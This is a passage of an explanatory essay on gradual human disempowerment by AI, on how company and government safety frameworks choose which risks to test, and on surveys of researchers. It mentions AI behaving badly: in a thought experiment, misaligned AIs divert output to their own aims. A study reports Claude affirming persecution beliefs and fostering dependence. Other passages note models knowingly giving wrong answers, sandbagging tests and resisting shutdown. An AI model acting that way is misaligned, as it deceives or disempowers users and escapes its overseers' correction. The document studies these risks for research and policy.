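Kulveit thought this gave leaders too much credit, because the person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serves the institution more than they control it. He asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which its citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why AI aligned to a state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, including protecting its people.

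Kulveit and Davidson also meant different things by "aligned". Kulveit meant a system that does what its developer wants and approves, and that resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thought such systems could still disempower everyone. Davidson said that if AI met that standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Once they had agreed on the definition, their remaining disagreement was about how institutions behave.

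### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument about incentives. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who can live on oil revenue has less need for a skilled, cooperative population and so less reason to invest in one. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every powerful actor in this position, because companies and governments would get their income from machines.

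The tax table above illustrates both the argument of *The Intelligence Curse* and that of Kulveit and colleagues. In the resource curse, the ruler stays in power, and the main victims of the intelligence curse are ordinary people who are no longer economically valuable to those above them. But Kulveit and colleagues think the rulers may eventually lose control too. Someone could accept everything in *The Intelligence Curse* and still agree with Davidson that the result would be power concentration.

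Davidson found this version of the argument much more convincing, and he regarded it as distinct from a coup. In a coup, people deliberately seize power, perhaps illegally. Here, an elite only has to let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, so laws against coups wouldn't help.

The remedies depend on whether ownership would continue to protect people. Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have their own powerful AI, and they want stronger democratic institutions. Davidson suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give every citizen a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. At a return of 5 per cent, a citizen with £400,000 would receive £20,000 a year without a new government decision. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, but a state that relied on that tax would be the kind of state they warn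 about. Davidson's scheme reduces that problem, though citizens would still need the state to protect their investments.

### Culture and resistance

Davidson argues that rich humans would also keep control of culture, because they would be its customers. AI might produce nearly everything people read and watch, but it would have to produce what they wanted. Although addictive or harmful culture might still spread, he expects its victims to lose money and status, and other people to imitate those who are doing well.

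Kulveit objected in the discussion that culture largely determines what customers want. As an example, he believed that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts about American politics influenced what Elon Musk thought, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than some of them. Davidson replied that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and that culture would not favour a habit as damaging as constant phone addiction. He also thought the comparison was imperfect because humans would own the AI systems that produced culture.

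One commenter used the history of monarchy against both the economic and the cultural argument. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France fought their parliaments and were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this, so kings did not quietly lose their powers to a growing bureaucracy. On this reading, AI would have to take some countries by force before the rest surrendered peacefully, which is much closer to the traditional picture of a takeover.

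The same commenter conceded that persuasion had also played a part. Louis's court read Voltaire, who had few equally witty opponents on the king's side. But the commenter argued that witty writing would no longer be scarce once AI could produce it. If defenders of human control funded just 1 per cent of the AI systems that produce content, their side might be equally entertaining, and readers could then choose the side they preferred.

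Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, each harm strengthens the next, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his view, people respond to what they think AI is doing, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is failing.

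He therefore expects movements against AI, movements against those movements, and countries that adopt it at very different speeds. People's expectations might cause some of the worst disruption before the technology itself arrives, a possibility he calls the "social singularity". This makes a smooth decline less likely, but people could still lose their influence, because a society can fight hard over AI and lose, or fight over the wrong part of it. Christiano's story also includes some opposition, but his citizens push for reform without knowing what to reform, and his cautious countries fall behind.

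### Davidson's strongest version

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other companies adapt their models for sale. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned and spend part of what they produce on aims of no value to anyone. Companies use them anyway because they are so productive.

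Suppose a fully obedient AI earns its owner 5 units a year. A less obedient one earns 1,000, spends 990 on its own projects and leaves the owner 10. The owner gets twice as much from the second AI, and anyone who refuses it gets poorer relative to everyone else. If all owners switch, people go from controlling everything their AI systems produce to controlling 1 per cent of it.

Culture then changes to make this feel acceptable. People decide that an AI has as much right to its hobbies as they have to theirs, or that AI is a worthy successor to humanity, and they stop caring what will happen in 20 years. They prefer AI that agrees with them. A few people still buy truthful systems and publish rigorous studies of the danger, but most take the warnings as an attack on their way of life.

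Davidson also gave reasons why the elite might not intervene. The elite includes hundreds of company owners, executives and officials, many of whom dislike each other. They don't expect to die, so they have less reason to make sacrifices. They also can't easily verify a deal. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to know whether that AI would keep a promise. The second country would refuse because it couldn't be sure the inspector wasn't a spy.

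He then asked whether the story would still hold if alignment were completely solved. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but not sell it, since honest answers would embarrass them and annoy customers. Managers who didn't want to admit this might deceive themselves as well. The few people who insisted on the truth might control less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and lose every vote on how to use the rest.

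Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely and didn't consider the danger large compared with power grabs or AI that seeks power. The exercise helps show that the story is hard to believe if truthful AI is widely available and people listen to it.

### Whether a warning would be enough

A problem that develops slowly seems to give people time to respond. Davidson thought work on gradual disempowerment could mostly wait, because researchers would understand it better once it had begun and would have powerful AI to help them. He thought preparing for a coup or an AI takeover was more urgent, because either may become obvious only when it is too late. He also doubted that mild misalignment would last, because companies could have millions of AIs research the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. Those AIs would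 either make rapid progress or turn out to be seriously misaligned themselves.

Davidson's objection is a good reason to put the work off if people stay able to act for as long as the problem lasts. Kulveit and colleagues deny that they would. The loss they describe affects elections, public debate and bargaining power, which are the means people would use to respond. An AI adviser could tell a voter exactly what was happening without making the vote any more effective. The advice is most useful to someone who still has power, so the objection is stronger for the leaders of governments and AI companies than for everyone else.

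*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, divides the problem into two phases. People lose if they fail in the first, and if they succeed, they still have to find a way to keep control of the future when AI outcompetes them at essentially everything. In the comments, one reader agreed that existing technical plans were necessary but not sufficient. Another objected that corrigibility was relevant to precisely this problem. A corrigible AI accepts correction from people, so its users could in principle take back a decision years after handing it over, though someone would still have to want it back and know what to do with it.

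Davidson also questioned whether handing over decisions is bad. He argued that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. He thought keeping control from such a system could be a grave mistake. Someone who values human control for its own sake will disagree with him even if they make the same predictions. Others might accept handing over control deliberately and object only to doing it by accident.

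### What researchers can measure

The largest body of direct evidence concerns conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, took part. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation might disempower the user. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on someone it had never heard from, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent word for word.

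A study of 1.5 million conversations found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. The rate was much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and it rose over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment.

That last result fits only one step in Davidson's strongest version, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and companies respond. Even there, a good rating straight after a conversation doesn't show what people would choose on reflection. The study measured the potential for harm in individual chats, so it can't show whether governments or employers need people less than before, which the argument about institutions requires.

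Kulveit and colleagues called for research to estimate how disempowered people are, and Duvenaud has proposed an index for tracking it. Such an index could naturally include the share of income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from them. Influence over decisions is harder to measure. Suppose officials receive 100 recommendations from an AI system, of which two are bad. Careful officials reject those two, while careless officials who reject two at random usually accept both bad ones. Both groups accept 98 per cent of the advice, so the acceptance rate can't be used to tell which group is in control. Testers could find out by slipping in bad recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

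Forecasts are much easier to find than measurements. In the August 2025 interview, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. This is one researcher's opinion, and a rising rate of worrying conversations is consistent with both his estimate and a far lower one.

### From a paper to the news

The argument quickly gained attention, though some readers were unsure how to respond to it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing a career, describes the problem as potentially very important but calls its analysis "exploratory". It gives several reasons why readers might make the problem a lower priority: advanced AI may solve it if people avoid the other dangers, it may fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and there may be no good solution.

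The profile mainly recommends research, and lists philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as backgrounds that may be particularly relevant. These are close to the skills that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found missing in 2019. The profile names four organisations where such research might be possible: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*; Forethought; Rethink Priorities; and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the new subject has some of the same supporters as the older ones.

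In October 2026, CBS News brought gradual disempowerment to a national audience in the United States with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship funded by a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI. The researchers in the story thought preparation should start now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours had agreed that some people should be working on the problem, but thought it was still unclear which preparations would help.

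## The lists of risks used by AI companies and governments

A company that builds advanced AI can't test a model for every possible harm, so it chooses a few to prepare for. By 2026, California and the European Union had turned some of these choices into legal duties. None of the main lists specifically required anyone to test for gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind had explained more openly than most companies why it left out such risks.

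### What Google DeepMind set aside

In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. The paper sorts the dangers into four areas.

| Area | What drives the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with bad intentions | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | A model gives answers it knows are wrong, and human checkers accept them |
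| Mistakes | A complicated world | An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, and burns it out |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar conditions | Many people and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault |

The researchers grouped together dangers that call for similar remedies. Misuse and misalignment are separate areas, even if both could cause the same blackout, because a company defends itself differently against a malicious user and a deceptive model. The plan covers these two areas and leaves out mistakes and structural risks.

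The researchers left out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already works against them. A company can make the system more capable, keep it away from situations with extreme stakes, add a check that blocks unsafe actions, and release the system in stages. Similar practices have made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though the researchers admit that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe". Their argument assumes that companies will use these practices. The plan also leaves out structural causes, such as the commercial pressure that led Uber's engineers to switch off an emergency brake.

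Each structural risk needs its own solution, and often new norms or institutions. A laboratory can retrain its model, but it can't create a regulator or sign a treaty. The researchers knew the subject well. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had argued with Krueger over the word "accident", and Allan Dafoe, another author, had helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019.

They also expected some of their technical work to help with structural risks. If developers can train a model to meet any target, governments can set requirements that are too vague to write as exact rules. For example, a law might require AI advisers to leave users able to decide for themselves. Good training methods could make compliance possible, but governments would still have to pass the law.

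The plan assumes what the researchers call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They think progress could still be very fast, because AI might speed up its own development. Under this assumption, they can prepare for the next few generations of models and postpone work on much stronger ones.

Continuity also makes it possible to use test scores as warnings. Suppose a company starts preparing when a model scores 70 on some test, and considers a model dangerous at 85. If its current model scores 65 and each new one gains 10 points, the next model scores 75 and the company has time to prepare. If the next model gains 30 points instead, it scores 95, and the company has a dangerous model before it has started preparing.

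A structural harm can grow even if a model's test scores don't change. A model that advises a hundred officials may have little effect on how a country is governed, but the effect could be large if the same model advises every official.

### How a risk gets a test

OpenAI has published some of the clearest rules for deciding what to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for certain capabilities, which it calls Tracked Categories. The company tests new models for these capabilities and must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. A capability belongs on the list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

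- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
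- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI decided that three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It put five more on a list for further research, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to deliberately underperform on tests.

Gradual disempowerment would have trouble meeting some of these criteria. Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path and argue that the loss of human influence could be permanent, so its slowness alone wouldn't rule it out. Severity is harder to show, because people might lose their political influence while growing richer and living longer, and OpenAI counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage. Measurability is probably the biggest obstacle, because OpenAI wants a test of what a model can do, whereas people's influence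 depends on how thousands of institutions use many different models.

Crossing a risk threshold can lead a company to slow its development of AI models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Monitoring of this kind added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. An incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI had no test that could have led to a pause over its models making voters less influential.

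Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google continues to look for other severe risks and has separate policies for less severe ones, but within the framework, a danger with no threshold can't count against a model's release.

### The lists compared

Google's thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Structural risks appear only as one of the ways faster AI research might lead to severe harm.

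Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. Another is for AI systems that have enough access and independence to sabotage important work. The last is for AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. This last threshold comes closest to a structural risk, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It expects AI to be good at AI research, which it considers "more tractable to assess" than research in the other fields.

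Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes two lists of risks in the Code. The first is broad and includes risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, such as harm to democratic processes. Companies have to consider which of these risks their models create. The second list has only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess these four.

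California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, also refers to 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident.

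The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers more risks than any of these documents, including systemic risks such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. But it is a scientific review for governments, so nobody has to test a model or change a policy because a risk appears in it.

| Document | What triggers tests or duties | What it describes without a threshold or firm duty |
|---|---|---|
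| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Google's framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Structural risks that faster AI research might make worse |
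| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research | Automated research in energy, robotics and weapons |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk a company identifies | Broad risks to health, rights and society that a company hasn't identified in its own model |
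| SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None | Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, including effects on jobs and autonomy |

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds and stole $200,000 each time, the total would be $2 billion, twice the limit in SB 53, but each fraud would be far below it. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would be much harder to describe 30 years of declining human influence that way.

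The lists resemble each other partly because of copying. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Companies now write new frameworks to comply with those laws. A risk missing from the early company documents could therefore easily be missing from the laws too, even if no legislator decided to exclude it.

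### What twelve companies left out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. It scored each one on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most didn't explain why they had chosen those and excluded others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying their exclusions. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover kinds of risk that weren't yet on its list. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA mentioned tests that might reveal new dangers, but none described a process for finding new kinds of risk.

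Cohere justified leaving out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI by arguing that research on how likely these dangers are was still methodologically immature and often lacked clear accounts of how the harm would occur. The EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies that sign it accept that precaution is particularly important when the data are too poor for a complete assessment. Cohere's standard keeps a company from spending money on imaginary dangers, but it also makes the company more likely to leave out risks that researchers have only recently begun to study.

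The scores measure written promises, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. Although they were outside assessors looking for gaps, they started from much the same categories as the companies. When they checked how many risks each company covered, they suggested four kinds: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four.

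### The case for a short list

A vague duty is hard to enforce. If a law told companies to protect democracy, one company could release a model after a brief internal discussion and another could withhold a nearly identical one, and both could say they had complied. With a threshold, an inspector can run the same test as the company and find out whether the company should have acted. Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks for using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that nobody has defined well enough to check. Adding risks that are even harder to measure would probably make this problem worse.

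The company also has to be able to reduce the risk. If only one company's model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, that company can remove the danger by blocking the requests or withholding the model. A single company can do much less about dependence on AI. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the AI that governments use, and one withdraws because officials are becoming too dependent. If four-fifths of its customers move to a competitor, total use falls by only 4 per cent.

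But this argument also applies to risks that are already on the lists, once several companies have similar models. Anthropic originally promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It explained that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more careful than the competitor. Google warns that some precautions are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

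Companies do plan for risks that no single company can control, but these are risks they can do something useful about before others cooperate, such as by blocking dangerous requests or securing a model against theft. It is less clear what a company should do in the meantime about a gradual loss of human influence.

Stelling and colleagues point out that if companies judge risk by comparison with competitors, their standards could weaken together. This could happen even if each company followed its own framework. It would be a structural risk created partly by how companies manage other risks, and tests of individual models wouldn't detect it.

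The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework. A company that promises to test for a risk nobody knows how to measure therefore exposes itself to a penalty that a more cautious competitor avoids. This gives companies a reason to word their frameworks carefully, and could also lead them to leave the risk out.

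### Attempts to widen the lists

Governments' early agenda was broader. For the first AI safety summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Companies came to base most of their thresholds on the first two, and few on societal harms. They address some societal harms in other ways. Anthropic, for instance, has a usage policy and a research programme on AI's effects on society. These arrangements can be valuable, but they don't provide the same grounds for delaying a release as a threshold does.

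OpenAI's original framework listed persuasion as a risk, with a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, arguing that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risk didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI was still responsible for its part even if society also needed to respond. He wanted persuasion to stay at least on the list for further research.

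Five months later, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. It told Axios that it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI and Google thus made opposite decisions about much the same ability. Whether a risk can be measured evidently depends partly on whether a company is willing to develop the measurements.

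OpenAI listed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in the governance framework it wrote to comply with the new laws. It still set no risk levels for manipulation, although it set them for the other three categories. The company argued that monitoring after release would often work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which may become recognisable only when many accounts start spreading the same message. But without risk levels, no test score would count as too manipulative for release. Even a threshold like Google's would cover only people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others, not citizens who gradually come to rely on honest AI advice.

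Other changes have made the existing categories stricter. In April 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research and misalignment, so that it would also respond to significant risks below its "severe" level. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework, but the additions it described were better monitoring, alignment and security during training. Neither company added a structural risk with its own threshold.

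Anthropic has gone somewhat further on power concentration. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer in the industry should make a strong case that insiders, including its chief executive, couldn't use AI to cause a catastrophe. This could make a coup by a company's leaders harder, but it doesn't protect against the kind of power concentration Davidson described that needs no coup. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

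The EU Code has the most room for new risks, because a company that identifies another systemic risk in its model must analyse that risk and decide whether it is acceptable. This duty applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the European Commission to enforce it only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The duty would probably not cover harm that builds up as millions of people use ordinary models.

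The same experts recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. They also asked the EU's AI Office to set up a small unit to follow developments in AI and work out their implications for the office. They wrote that the office's staff were exceptional, but that looking ahead was "nobody's job" because urgent deadlines took up so much of their time.

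## What researchers believed and what they worked on

The lists of risks that companies and governments use show which risks they prepare for, but not which ones researchers consider most likely. Larger surveys in the 2010s had covered how likely AI experts thought a catastrophe was. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who already worked on AI safety and governance what would be most likely to cause one.

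### Five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at organisations such as FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. They chose the five most prominent scenarios in earlier debate, including two from Christiano's "What failure looks like".

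| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many AI systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence |
| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI |
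| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Most of those that some respondents described in comments had no public write-up, and people had explored the rest in less detail than the named five. "Other" can cover any number of scenarios, so each may be less likely than any named one, but respondents clearly thought the named five left a lot out. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50 per cent.

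Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5 per cent or less, and another quarter 20 per cent or more. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. On average, answers lay 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents weren't confident in their answers either, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

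Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports from the fuller results that the median respondent gave AI about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent. A typical respondent would therefore have given each named scenario only about a 1 per cent chance. People working on policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried slightly more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems.

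In the same survey, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that this scenario had nevertheless received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in about the previous four years. This suggests a gap between what researchers believed and what they worked on, although the survey measured only beliefs and the remark about scrutiny was the surveyors' judgement.

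People could also lower their estimate without coming to doubt a fast takeoff. Suppose someone gives "Superintelligence" a 10 per cent chance, then decides there is a 40 per cent chance that a different catastrophe would happen first. Their estimate falls to 6 per cent, although they find a fast takeoff as plausible as before.

The survey's wording also caused problems. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, if anyone had built one. The surveyors agreed that they should have been clearer. Some of the 20 per cent for "other" may therefore reflect concern about catastrophes that AI could have prevented. The scenarios also overlapped, since a war in which armies lose control of their AI systems could fit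 more than one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only abbreviated results and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

### What later surveys asked

Later surveys asked about a wider range of subjects. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 specialists rate areas of technical research from a list of 105. The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on two questions. Importance was whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the average scores:

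promise = importance × tractability

Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, and the product of the two gave it a promise score of 19.7 out of 25. Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked consistently high.

Specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated only the areas they knew, and they were recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area. Those who have spent years studying interacting agents, for example, probably think the subject is important. Some areas received very few ratings, and the area that ranked highest for promise had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The survey also deliberately left out governance and social factors, so it couldn't show how specialists would have ranked structural risks.

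*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, included social risks. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which they answer over several rounds so that researchers can see where they agree. MIT Sloan lists the five risks they thought most likely to produce the most severe harms: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

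The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts thought practical precautions would reduce these harms. Even with those precautions, they saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from each of power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

A "catastrophe" in this survey could be much less than extinction. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary by the researchers, defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If nobody took new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance above 10 per cent. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

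1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

This figure is less extreme than it sounds because the threshold for financial losses is low. The categories also overlap, so the real total could be much lower.

These answers aren't comparable with those from 2020, when respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe had already happened. But they show that experts took competition and concentrated power seriously when asked about them directly.

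### Counting papers

To compare these beliefs with effort, researchers have counted papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, selected from 2,783 that its searches had found by November 2023. It sorted them into eight types of risk, building on an earlier scheme from DeepMind. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers in data;
2. lack of monitoring;
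3. badly specified systems;
4. lack of control over a system's behaviour;
5. unsafe exploration;
6. deliberate attacks on a system;
7. conditions that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, which included direct work on existential risk.

None of the eight is specifically about interactions between AI systems, competition between companies or a slow loss of human influence. The review cites papers on safety and cooperation among several learning agents, but lists them as examples of a research method. It also puts work on the wider context of a system's use in the lack-of-control category, so the totals alone don't show that either kind of work existed.

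The search terms also affected which papers the review found. The main database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. "Robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data, but a paper on how automation weakens trade unions might use none of these words. The review also left out discussions on online forums, where Christiano and Critch had published their scenarios.

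In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, dated January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
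| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 |

This count relied on the distinction between accident and misuse. Delaney and colleagues defined safe AI development as making systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks. They recognised that research on the context around AI systems could be valuable, but left it out.

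The multi-agent safety category contained no papers, but companies had done some work on the subject. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies among several agents, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues explained that their search missed such work partly because some titles lacked the right keywords and some first authors came from outside the company.

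Control means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. It fits the field's oldest worries very well and doesn't involve multiple agents, so the framing axes can't easily explain why the companies had published nothing on it. A simpler explanation is that control was new. Delaney and colleagues described both control and multi-agent safety as "nascent", which may also partly explain why the companies had published nothing on the latter.

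Even the larger numbers are uncertain. Arthur Conmy reported in a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study, that its data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, points out that Delaney and colleagues covered only technical safety work before deployment. Dependence on AI develops after deployment, as people use it.

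### Papers and people in 2025

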